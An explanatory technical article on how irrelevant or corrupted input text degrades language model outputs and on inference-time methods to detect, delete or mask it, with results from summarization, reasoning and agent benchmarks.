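# Detecting and removing noise from language model inputs at inference time, without retraining

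## Input noise, distribution shift and filters that leave the model unchanged

Language model inputs often contain noise, which is text that is irrelevant to the task or that corrupts information the task needs. Examples include web addresses copied along with an article, lines of code, a sentence from another page, and words that a scanner misread. Noise tends to lower the quality of the output. One remedy is to retrain the model on noisy examples. Another, which usually takes less compute, is to deal with the noise at inference time, while the model is running, without changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

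Krishna, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise*, built a filter of this kind for models that write summaries. In one example, they placed random web addresses between the sentences of a news article on UK industrial output, one for a page on Robben Island and another for an Italian film festival. The model's summary of the clean article said that activity in industry and construction had slowed in February. Its summary of the noisy article was fluent but uninformative: "Here are some of the highlights from the latest economic data for the UK". After the filter deleted the parts it flagged as noise, the model again summarized the news about industry and construction, writing that activity "shrank in February". The reference summary also uses "shrank", so the filtered version matched it by one more word than the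 clean version did, probably by luck.

The problem is usually described as distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines shift in terms of the input X and the right output Y. If P(X, Y) is the same in training and in use, there is no shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change, so that P_train(X) ≠ P_use(X), but P(Y|X), the relation between an input and its right output, stays the same. Under semantic shift, that relation changes too. A web address in the middle of an article is a covariate shift, because it makes the article unusual without changing the right summary. A filter can help in such cases because the unusual input still contains an ordinary one with the same right output.

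### What deletion can and cannot repair

Additive noise is extra text inserted into an input without changing the original words or their order. Krishna and colleagues used lines of Python code, emoji, web addresses and random sentences from the web. Deleting the inserted text would therefore restore the clean input exactly, but a filter may not be able to identify which text to delete.

Substitutive noise damages the useful words themselves. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) lists the four character edits that researchers commonly use to imitate misspellings: insertion, deletion, substitution and transposition. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, give the example of an instruction in which "Evaluate" has become "Evaluane" and "classify" has become "clahsify". These words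 need to be corrected, because deleting them would remove both of the instruction's verbs. Recent models often guess the intended word, but *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that typing errors still lower scores, more so on reasoning tasks than on simple classification.

Research on noisy input predates modern language models. In *Summarization of Noisy Documents*, Jing, Lopresti and Shih (2003) ran a pilot study on four news articles, each in ten noisy versions. Five versions were scans of real pages (a clean print, a fax, a dark photocopy, a light photocopy and a crooked page), and five had random character errors at rates from 5% to 25%. For the original articles, 85% of the distinct words in the automatic summaries also appeared in summaries made by people. At an error rate of 5%, the figure was 55%. Corrupted words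 explain most of that fall, because only 61% of the words in the noisy articles still matched the originals, so even a summarizer that picked the right sentences would have copied the errors.

In the pilot, one of the programs that split text into sentences found only three in a dark photocopy of a 24-sentence article, which is a problem for any method that deletes one sentence at a time. Jing and colleagues also tried to measure noise without a clean copy for comparison, scoring each document by how rare its three-letter sequences were in ten days of Associated Press news. The average score rose from 2.30 for the originals to 4.14 at the highest error rate, but the ranges for clean and noisy documents overlapped, so the score could not be used alone.

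A distractor is fluent text that is irrelevant to the question. *System 2 Attention (Is Something You Might Need Too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023) gives an example from a school arithmetic problem. Mary has three times as much candy as Megan, who has 5 pieces, and then adds 10 more. The problem also mentions that Max has 1000 more books than Mary. The right answer is 25, but Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat included the books in its equation and answered 328. Deleting the sentence about Max corrects the error. That sentence reads normally and is irrelevant only because the question is about candy, so a filter has to take the question into account.

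Distractors can do more harm the more they resemble the question. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores over eleven tests for Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model from 2025. The average was 77.8 on clean inputs, 70.8 with a random document added, and 48.0 with a passage written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. A random document is both additive noise and a distractor, so the boundary between the two is not sharp.

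Inputs can also differ from the training data because they come from another domain. *Domain* has no precise definition, according to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), but it broadly means a collection of texts with its own topics or style, such as fiction, biomedical papers or telephone calls. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a summarizer on BBC articles and gave it articles from CNN. A common failure was the summary "All images are copyrighted". Deleting text does not help here, because the whole document differs from the training data and the user wants all of it summarized. A filter that removes unfamiliar text may even delete sentences that the summary needs.

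### Tokens, vectors and scores

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden-state vector. These vectors help detect noise because texts of a similar kind tend to have similar vectors. Ren and colleagues represent a text of L tokens by the average of its final-layer vectors, z = (h₁ + … + h_L)/L.

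Attention mixes information between tokens. It updates each token's vector with a weighted sum over other tokens, giving closer matches larger weights. Irrelevant tokens usually get small weights rather than zero, so noise can affect the vectors of useful words.

Language models use attention in two main ways. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder reads the whole input, and each token attends to the text on both sides of it. The decoder writes the output while attending to the vectors from the encoder. PEGASUS, the Google summarizer in the UK example, is an encoder-decoder model. A decoder-only model, such as Llama, treats input and output as one continuous text, and each token attends only to what came before. Most large language models now in use are decoder-only.

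Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For tokens x₁ to xₙ it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁) ).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, equal to that of a choice between 20 equally likely tokens. High perplexity can indicate gibberish, but code, web addresses and mathematics often have high perplexity too, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

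ROUGE, the standard score for summaries, measures overlap with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Of the fourteen words in the UK example's reference, the clean article's summary contains eleven, the filtered article's twelve, and the noisy article's one, "the" (or two, if "UK" counts as a match for "UK's"). The example also shows a weakness of ROUGE-1, which treats the difference between output slowing and shrinking as one word among fourteen, although that difference matters a good deal to an economist.

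For a noise filter, precision is the share of the deleted text that was noise, and recall is the share of the noise that the filter deleted. A filter that deletes everything has perfect recall but leaves no text to summarize. The filter deletes text that scores above a threshold, so precision and recall both depend on where that threshold is set. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate noise from clean text across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen piece of noise scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of clean text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

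None of these detection measures shows how much better the output became. For that one can use the recovery fraction:

recovery fraction = (filtered score − noisy score) / (clean score − noisy score).

Suppose a summarizer scores 40 on clean articles, 30 on noisy ones and 37 after filtering. The filter recovers 7 of the 10 points lost to noise, so the recovery fraction is 0.7. Full repair would give 1. If filtering had lowered the score to 28, the fraction would be −0.2, meaning the filter did harm. The fraction is unstable when noise does little damage, because the denominator, the number of points lost to noise, is then close to zero. Calculating it also requires an oracle, a comparison run that uses information no deployed system has, in this case the clean input. Researchers can therefore calculate the fraction in an experiment, but operators generally cannot do so in deployment.

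### What "without retraining" can mean

A frozen model is one whose weights do not change. Methods that freeze the answering model still differ in how much they fit other parts of the system.

Some methods involve no training and rely on a prompt. Weston and Sukhbaatar ask the model to rewrite its input without the irrelevant parts and then answer from the rewritten version. Agrawal and colleagues prompt a model with a few worked examples to correct the errors in an instruction. Anyone who can send text to a model can use these methods, but they require at least one extra call.

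Krishna and colleagues run two sets of documents through the summarizer, 10,000 of the kind it was trained on and 10,000 from the general web, and calculate the mean and covariance of each set's vectors. Their score, relative Mahalanobis distance, compares a new text's distances from the two sets. They describe the method as needing no extra training, and it does leave the model's weights unchanged, but the means and covariances are fitted to data. The method needs access to the model's hidden states, which rules out most models that companies offer only through a text interface.

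A filter can also be a small classifier trained on top of a frozen model. *Sentinel* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) records what share of its attention each part of a small language model gives to each sentence. This yields 336 numbers per sentence, which a logistic regression turns into a score for keeping or dropping it. Only the regression is trained, but this requires labelled examples of useful and useless sentences. This approach is closely related to fitted statistics. Ren and colleagues also tried a logistic regression on their stored vectors, and showed that relative Mahalanobis distance reduces to such a classifier under certain conditions.

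The remaining option is a second model that cleans or scores the text before it reaches the main model. Krishna and colleagues used GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, in this role as a baseline. Sun (2019), in *Contextual Text Denoising with Masked Language Models*, used a ready-made model that fills in blanks to correct misspelt words from their context. In his example, Google Translate turned a sentence about "a fat dack swimming in the leake" into Chinese about a fat person. This approach leaves the main model unchanged but requires running a second one. *Sentinel* belongs both here and among the classifiers, because its small model chooses sentences for a separate, larger model to read. Agrawal and colleagues also tested a cleaner that they had fine-tuned on 2,900 pairs of damaged and undamaged texts, so "without retraining" in that case describes only the model that gives the answer.

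Noise-augmented training, by contrast, changes the answering model's weights. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers fine-tuned models on questions mixed with irrelevant passages, so that the models learned to tell useful passages from distracting ones. *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2024) does this with examples chosen to be hard for the model. Such training has to anticipate the noise to some extent, and Sun objects that it is expensive and affects performance on clean text.

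Training a model to handle noise can also backfire. Lee and colleagues tested several remedies on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, with misleading passages in the input. The untreated model averaged 24.6. Supervised fine-tuning on noisy examples lowered the average to 16.7, while reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for picking out the helpful information raised it to 33.4. A prompt, which left the weights unchanged, reached 25.0. To substitute for training on distractors of this kind, a filter would have to close most of the gap between the prompt and reinforcement learning.

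## Measuring how much damage the noise does

Before building a filter, it helps to know how much there is to recover. The damage is the difference between the clean score and the noisy score, two of the three scores in the recovery fraction, and measuring it requires no filter. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), a paper on biomedical text classification, adds a fourth score, for clean text that has passed through the repair step. This score is worth planning from the start because it shows whether the step harms clean inputs.

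The measured damage depends heavily on how researchers choose the noise, so a damage figure means little without that information. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) puts an irrelevant sentence in front of a prompt, and by default picks the sentence that does the most damage to that prompt. With gentler ways of choosing, such as picking at random, the measured damage is smaller.

### Random insertions in summarization

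Krishna and colleagues chose noise unrelated to the documents. They inserted one of four kinds (code, emoji, web addresses or random sentences) at random positions between the sentences of each document, until it made up 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the tokens. A document with 50% noise is therefore twice its original length.

The documents came from four datasets. XSum and CNN/DailyMail contain news articles, SAMSum contains chat conversations, and Reddit TIFU contains posts in which people describe their own mistakes. For each dataset, the team tested three sizes of PEGASUS (50, 200 and 500 million parameters) that had already been fine-tuned on that dataset.

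PEGASUS cuts off any input above a maximum length, so noise can push the end of an article past the cut-off. A filter can then seem to repair the summary when it has only restored the missing ending. To avoid this, Krishna and colleagues kept only documents of at most half the maximum length. That left 84% of the SAMSum conversations and about two thirds of XSum and Reddit TIFU, but only 26% of CNN/DailyMail, so the results for CNN/DailyMail describe its shorter articles. The figures also exclude the damage noise does in deployment when it causes the end of a document to be cut off.

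Quality fell almost steadily as noise increased. The table shows how many ROUGE-1 points the smallest and largest models lost at 50% noise.

| Dataset | Clean score (small / large) | Code | Random sentences | Web addresses | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 43.4 / 48.9 | 11.8 / 1.4 | 11.0 / 6.3 | 6.9 / 1.6 | 11.6 / 1.1 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 44.5 / 46.2 | 7.8 / 4.0 | 1.9 / 1.4 | 2.3 / 1.3 | 0.5 / 0.3 |
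| SAMSum | 50.6 / 53.5 | 5.8 / 3.3 | 10.8 / 11.3 | 4.1 / 3.0 | 1.3 / 0.2 |
| Reddit TIFU | 24.1 / 27.5 | 6.1 / 7.1 | 2.9 / 6.0 | 3.0 / 2.9 | 3.8 / 4.9 |

The largest loss was 11.8 points, for the small model on XSum with code as the noise. Averaged over all datasets and model sizes, random sentences lowered scores by 6.4 points, code by 6.2, web addresses by 3.5 and emoji by 3.2. Krishna and colleagues suspect that addresses and emoji did less harm because the training data already contained some. The ranking varies by dataset, with code by far the most harmful on CNN/DailyMail and random sentences the most harmful on SAMSum. Point losses are also not comparable across datasets, because clean scores differ. Code lowered the medium-sized model's score on Reddit TIFU by 8.0 points, which is 30% of its clean score, while the 11.8-point loss on XSum was 27%.

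Larger models lost less on average. The small model lost 5.7 points, the medium one 5.3 and the large one 3.5. Most of that improvement comes from XSum, where the average loss fell from 10.3 points to 2.6. On Reddit TIFU, the large model lost more than the small one. Krishna and colleagues conclude that scaling up may not solve the problem. That seems fair for this range of sizes, although 500 million parameters is tiny by current standards. They ran each experiment only once, without redrawing the random noise, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

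Noise sometimes made the model fail completely. With code inserted into XSum articles, the medium-sized model's summary was a lone full stop 145 times, compared with once for the clean articles. "A chronology of key events:" appeared 108 times, compared with never, and "All images are copyrighted." went from 7 times to 62. That last sentence was the reference summary for 39 articles in the training data, and Ren and colleagues had already seen it as an output without any inserted noise. Krishna and colleagues suggest that noise can make the model fall back on frequent sequences from its training set, regardless of the input. The failure also appeared on Reddit TIFU, where the most common bad summary was a colon, but not on the other two datasets. Anyone running such a system can count repeated outputs as a simple warning sign, because this requires neither reference summaries nor clean copies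 of the input.

### Long distractors and reasoning models

Few people would now choose PEGASUS for summarization, so the effect of noise on current models matters more. NoisyBench, a test suite that Lee and colleagues published in January 2026, tests far stronger models with far longer insertions. Its eleven datasets cover four kinds of work: answering questions from retrieved documents, reasoning (including competition mathematics and graduate-level science), alignment (such as whether answers show social bias), and using tools as a customer-service agent.

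Each of its 2,766 questions appears in four versions: alone, with random documents, with random chat histories, and with a hard distractor, which resembles the question. Most insertions exceed 12,000 tokens. The document questions already had hard distractors, and Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote those for the reasoning and alignment questions. A model then checked that each distractor neither changed the answer nor gave it away, and the team discarded the 2.7% of samples that failed. A distractor therefore counts as "irrelevant" here if it passes that check, which is a disputable definition.

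| Model | Clean | Random documents | Random chats | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

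Every model lost ground in every noisy version. The size of the losses, however, owes something to the way Lee and colleagues averaged the eleven scores. They used the harmonic mean, which for n scores is

H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ).

A low score pulls the harmonic mean down more than the ordinary average, because its large reciprocal dominates the sum of reciprocals. For scores of 80 and 20, the ordinary average is 50 and the harmonic mean is 32. With ordinary averages, Gemini-2.5-Pro's four figures would be 80.2, 74.2, 67.3 and 57.0. The order is the same, but the model's score with hard distractors would be 29% below its clean score instead of 38%.

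The effect is greatest for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open model and the source of the paper's headline drop of "up to 80%". With hard distractors, it scored 0.8 on the retail customer-service test, and that score accounts for most of the fall in its harmonic mean from 32.4 to 6.3. Without the retail test, the harmonic mean falls by about half, from 41.5 to 20.3. The customer-service tests also have the strictest scoring in the suite. They count a task only if the model succeeds on every attempt, while the other tests give credit if any attempt succeeds. The harmonic mean therefore gives the most weight to the tests where a very low score is easiest to get.

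The individual scores are more informative than either average because the damage varies widely by task and model. Hard distractors lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics, but from 74.8 to 25.2 on the retail test. On questions that require combining several documents, its score fell from 84 to 33, while the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell only from 77 to 72. An operator deciding whether to use a filter would do better to test the intended model on the intended task than to rely on these averages.

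Lee and colleagues also varied the size of the model and the position of the noise. In the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, noise generally hurt larger models less, but increasing the size beyond 8 billion parameters helped little. Random chats did the most harm when they came after the question, because the model tended to answer the last message. Putting the question at the end may be the simplest precaution.

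Irrelevant material is not always this harmful. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), open models had to follow a four-step chain of rules with irrelevant rules mixed in. Most were still accurate with 32 irrelevant rules, and gpt-oss:20b had a perfect score with 128. The 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64, so the effect again varies by model.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

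Newer models can look almost unaffected by additive noise. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (July 2026), Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words (random strings of three to eight letters) in front of questions from four tests of knowledge and reasoning. They ran the models with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. The average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by at most 0.9 points on any test.

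Single answers were much less steady. The team asked each question 20 times without the pseudo-words and 20 times with them, and recorded the change in accuracy, Δᵢ, for each question i. From these changes they calculated two measures. Instability is the average size of the change, whether up or down:

instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|.

Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the 10% of questions that lost the most. It would be above zero even if the noise had no effect, because a model's answers vary from one try to the next. Zhang and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by resampling the clean runs, and subtracted it.

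When gibberish was added to the input, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 2.1 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, but 26.2 points on the worst tenth of questions. Mistral-Large-3 lost 3.0 points on GPQA, a graduate science test, and 53.2 on its worst tenth. The average losses were small because scores rose on other questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA. As few as ten tokens of gibberish produced measurable instability. The affected questions differed almost completely between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. A test set of "noise-sensitive questions" built for one model would therefore be of little use for another.

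These results are hard to reconcile with NoisyBench's. Both include GPQA, where random documents lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 84.4 to 72.0 in NoisyBench, while pseudo-words slightly raised GPT-5.5's score here. The models, inserted text and scoring all differ, so the comparison cannot show which difference explains the gap. The type of text is probably not the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also found instability in GPT-5.4 with random web pages and unrelated earlier questions, and the earlier questions disturbed it most on average.

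The recovery fraction is not useful for evaluating filters when noise does not change average performance. Any benefit from filtering would then have to appear in the worst results, and measuring those requires many repeated runs per question.

### Damage to the words themselves

Substitutive noise still lowers the average accuracy of strong models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard in 10% of the words. GPT-5.4's average accuracy across four reasoning tests fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With reasoning turned on, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%.

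Zhu and colleagues also tested additive noise, using fillers such as "um" and "you know". On school arithmetic problems, the open model Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on clean text and 84.0% with fillers. Its score fell to 70.6% with keyboard errors and to 56.9% with adjacent letters swapped. In this experiment, most of the damage came from misspellings, which a filter cannot repair by deleting text, while the fillers it could safely delete did almost no harm.

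Real recognition errors can be worse. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on extracting purchase details from receipts. The model scored 0.87 on the extracted values when it read a correct transcription, but 0.49, 0.28 and 0.15 when it read the output of three text-recognition programs. The choice of program made more difference than most of the noise types in the experiments above, so replacing the program may work better than cleaning up its output.

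Several kinds of noise together can also do more harm than one alone. On company financial reports, *V-FiLLM* (2026) found that six kinds of noise lowered Gemma-31B's score by an average of 27.3 points and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 29.6. Irrelevant extra text was among the less harmful kinds, lowering each model's score by less than 20 points. With all the noise combined, Gemma-31B scored only 26% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash only 17%.

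*Beyond Clean Text* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, June 2026), a study of Bangla news, suggests that the type of model matters as well. The researchers compared decoder-only language models with encoder-only models, which label each word. The task was event detection, which means finding the word that signals an event and assigning it to one of 40 types. They trained the models on clean news, then tested them on clean news, the same news with typing errors in 10% to 40% of the words, and automatic transcripts of television broadcasts. They scored the models by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every event type equal weight.

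BanglaBERT large, an encoder built for Bangla, scored 68.9 on clean text and an average of 54.3 on the two kinds of noisy text, a loss of 14.6 points. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.6 to 54.9, a loss of 2.7. Llama's advantage was clearest when the error fell on the word that signals the event. When errors affected only the surrounding words, most of the differences between the two types of model were not statistically significant.

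However, the size of the loss is a poor guide to which model to use. BanglaBERT and Llama scored about the same on noisy text. XLM-R large, a multilingual encoder, lost 11.4 points but still scored 59.2, more than any of the generative models with the same clean training. Llama's small loss also depended on having definitions of the events in its training examples and prompts. Without them, it lost 6.9 points. The transcripts also contain different sentences from the clean test, so part of each loss may come from differences in sentence difficulty rather than transcription errors.

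One noise level can also give a misleading picture, because models may degrade at different rates. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured 13 levels, up to the corruption of half the words or characters. For 18 decoder-only models they compared the probabilities that a model gives to the next token after clean and after noisy text, and fitted the agreement between the two with the curve

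agreement(ε) = A·exp(−kε) + (1 − A),

where ε is the share of words or characters corrupted, k is the speed of the decline, and 1 − A is the agreement that remains however much noise there is. When words were missing, the models followed almost the same curve, with a typical spread of 2.0% between them. With wrong characters the spread was 4.8%.

Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to tokenization. Removing a word leaves the other tokens intact, while one wrong letter can split a word into several unrelated tokens, and each tokenizer splits it differently. Measurements of typing errors are therefore less likely to apply to other models. The curves show changes in a model's predictions rather than in its accuracy, so they can help in choosing which noise levels to test but cannot replace testing on the actual task.

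### The newest models

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published tests of how input noise affects the latest models (GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2). The closest is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a reliability test that includes Gemini 4 but uses clean inputs. Its questions are easy, many are about images, and they come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but the chance of getting all sixteen tries at a group right, four on each variant, averaged only 85.8%. Anyone testing these models with noisy inputs would have to account for this inconsistency before attributing any failure to the noise.

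*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested slightly older models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools, after altering the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. On professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6 and Claude Opus 5 from 81.0 to 68.2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored highest of the ten models on unaltered inputs, fell from 88.0 to 47.0. More capable models tended to lose less, but the trend was not statistically significant.

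Those figures combine three kinds of alteration: removing information, adding irrelevant information and making information wrong. Only the second is additive noise. Xu and colleagues report separate results for each kind for five of the ten models, none of them from OpenAI or Anthropic. Adding irrelevant information did the most harm on the professional tasks, while removing information did the most harm on a second set of tasks involving everyday software. Each set has only 25 tasks, so each task is worth four points and small differences between models are unreliable.

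In its November technical report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the Russian company Yandex gives the clearest measurement of the damage from additive noise in a model released late in 2026. It tested the model on factual questions accompanied by retrieved documents that were related to the question but did not contain the answer. Accuracy was 30% to 40% lower than on the same questions without documents. Yandex had trained the model on long inputs in which the documents always held the answer, and concluded that the model had learned to rely on them too heavily. The same training had raised its scores on standard long-input tests, which did not reveal the problem. After Yandex added training questions with irrelevant documents, the drop in accuracy shrank to 10%.

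## Choosing between deleting noise and blocking it inside the model

A filter that has located noise can delete the text, or leave it in place and stop the model from using it. Blocking seems to take less compute, because many detectors find the noise only after the model has processed the whole input, and deleting it then requires processing the remaining text again. Whether blocking is good enough depends on how the noise affects the model's output.

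### Corruption and distraction in an encoder-decoder

Krishna and colleagues describe two ways that noise in an article can affect its summary. Corruption happens in the encoder, where attention lets the noise change the vectors of the article's words. Distraction happens in the decoder, which attends to the vectors of the noise while it generates the summary. If neither occurred, the noisy and clean versions of an article would produce the same summary.

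To check whether noise corrupts the vectors of clean tokens, the team scored those tokens before and after adding noise, using a score that rises as text looks less like the training data. When they inserted code into XSum articles, the scores of the original words rose, even though the words were the same. Other datasets and noise types showed the same effect to varying degrees. The higher scores show that the vectors changed, but not that the change harmed the summaries.

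The researchers used an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what depends on it, to test how noise harms summaries. The 200-million-parameter PEGASUS model encoded whole documents in which half the tokens were noise. The researchers then discarded the vectors of the noisy tokens, which they could identify because they had inserted them, and the decoder wrote its summary from the remaining vectors. The discarded vectors could no longer distract the decoder, so any remaining loss in quality compared with the clean input had to come from noise corrupting the other tokens' vectors during encoding.

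In most combinations of dataset and noise type, the summaries recovered only partly, so both routes contributed. XSum and SAMSum improved the most. CNN/DailyMail did not improve with any of the four noise types, which suggests that corruption caused nearly all of its loss. On Reddit TIFU, discarding the vectors of web addresses or random sentences lowered the scores further, and Krishna and colleagues infer that the decoder made some use of those vectors. This may be because information flows in both directions in an encoder, so the noise vectors also hold information about the post.

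A filter for such a model should therefore delete the noisy text and then run the encoder again. If the filter finds all the noise and nothing else, this removes both kinds of damage. The first pass produces the vectors used for detection, for example by scoring each sentence's distance from the training data, and the second encodes the shortened text. Reusing the first set of vectors would avoid the second pass but keep the corruption. The extra computation is moderate because the encoder processes all the tokens together, while the decoder runs once for every token it writes.

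Decoder-only models have a similar problem. To avoid repeating work, they store two vectors per token and layer, called keys and values, in a KV cache. *KVEraser* (2026) explains that because each token attends only to earlier ones, the cache before a deleted passage remains valid, but the entries after it still reflect the deleted text. Exact removal means recomputing the cache from the deletion onwards. In a 10,000-token input, that is about 1,000 tokens if the noise is at token 9,000, but about 9,500 if it is at token 500. This recomputation is most wasteful when a short deletion comes before a long text, and *KVEraser* looks for ways to avoid it.

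### How irrelevant text weakens the right answer

*The Intrusion Pathway*, from November 2026, examines the damage noise does inside five decoder-only models and tests a way to block it. Its main example is the prompt "The capital of Germany is", which should continue with "Berlin". The researchers put different texts in front of the prompt and recorded the change in the logit of "Berlin". A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. If the other logits stay the same, a change of Δ multiplies the odds of "Berlin" against any other token by e^Δ, which gives the last column of the table.

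| Kind of context | Text before the prompt | Change in logit of "Berlin" | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the answer | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 | 122 |
| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 | 6.0 |
| Random word | Calculator. | −0.2 | 0.82 |
| Irrelevant, short | Computers are useful. | −1.1 | 0.33 |
| Irrelevant, longer | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 | 0.10 |
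| False | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 | 0.07 |

The longer sentence about computers did almost as much harm as the false statement, although it suggests no other capital. Averaged over the full set of factual questions, short irrelevant texts lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45 in Llama-3.1-8B but raised it by 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B. Texts that stated the answer raised its logit by only 0.5 to 1.0 on average, depending on the model, so the +4.8 in the example is unusually large.

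The researchers looked at attention heads to find the source of the loss. Each layer has several heads, each with its own attention weights. At the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token, a head collects information from the tokens it attends to and adds the result, called the head's write, to that position's vector.

In the heads that the team studied, the part of the output that came from the irrelevant context (e.g. "Computers") promoted words from that context and had almost no direct effect on the right answer (e.g. "Berlin"). The right answer lost support mainly because the same heads contributed less from the question and the other remaining tokens.

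The team selected these "intrusion heads" with a score that combines the two signs of trouble, attention to irrelevant context and loss of support for the right answer:

s(h) = (1/N) Σ aᵢ · max(0, Dᵢ − D′ᵢ).

For prompt i, aᵢ is the share of head h's attention from the last position that goes to the irrelevant context. Dᵢ is the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit without the context, and D′ᵢ is its contribution with the context. If 30% of a head's attention goes to the context and its contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.3, that prompt adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the sum. A head scores zero if none of its attention goes to the context or if its contribution never falls. The score only measures whether attention to the context and a drop in contribution occur together, so the researchers still had to intervene on the heads to test whether they affected the model's answers.

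Some high-scoring heads also help the model find answers in useful context. The researchers excluded those and kept about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total. They selected these heads using factual questions. When they repeated the selection on five other tasks, at least nine of the ten heads were the same each time, so an operator may need to select heads only once per model.

Researchers have linked distraction to other heads besides intrusion heads. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) identified heads responsible for "contextual entrainment", a model's tendency to give a higher logit to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the twenty highest-scoring intrusion heads is among the 36 published entrainment heads. Masking entrainment heads also helps. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), masking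 2% to 4% of heads reduced average entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11 and raised accuracy with context in five of six models. So it seems unlikely that one small set of heads causes all the damage.

### What masking ten heads recovers

The mask stops the selected heads from attending to the context from the last position. It leaves the text in the input, and all other heads can still attend to it. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so the share that went to the context moves to the other tokens. Let P be the part of a head's write that comes from the context, U the part that comes from everything else, and a the share of attention on the context. If the head's inputs stay the same, masking changes its write from

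P + U to U / (1 − a).

This removes the unwanted write P and strengthens U, which is what the head reads from the question. With a = 0.2, U becomes 25% larger. The researchers tested the two effects separately and found that removing P did more to reduce support for the irrelevant words, while enlarging U increased the heads' direct support for the right answer. Switching the heads off would also have removed U.

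They then tested the mask on four tasks. GSM-IC adds one irrelevant sentence to a school arithmetic problem, and GSM-DC adds irrelevant quantities and calculations. HotpotQA adds Wikipedia paragraphs that do not help answer the question, and PubMedQA adds irrelevant medical abstracts. The table gives the recovery fractions as percentages.

| Task | About ten heads masked | Twenty heads masked | Oracle |
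|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

Masking twenty heads recovered less because that set included heads that also read useful context. For each token the model generates, the oracle replaces the entire vector at the last position in one late layer with the vector from a run on the clean input. This is a generous reference point because in Llama-3.1-8B only two of the 32 layers run after the replacement, so the output should be close to the clean run's almost automatically.

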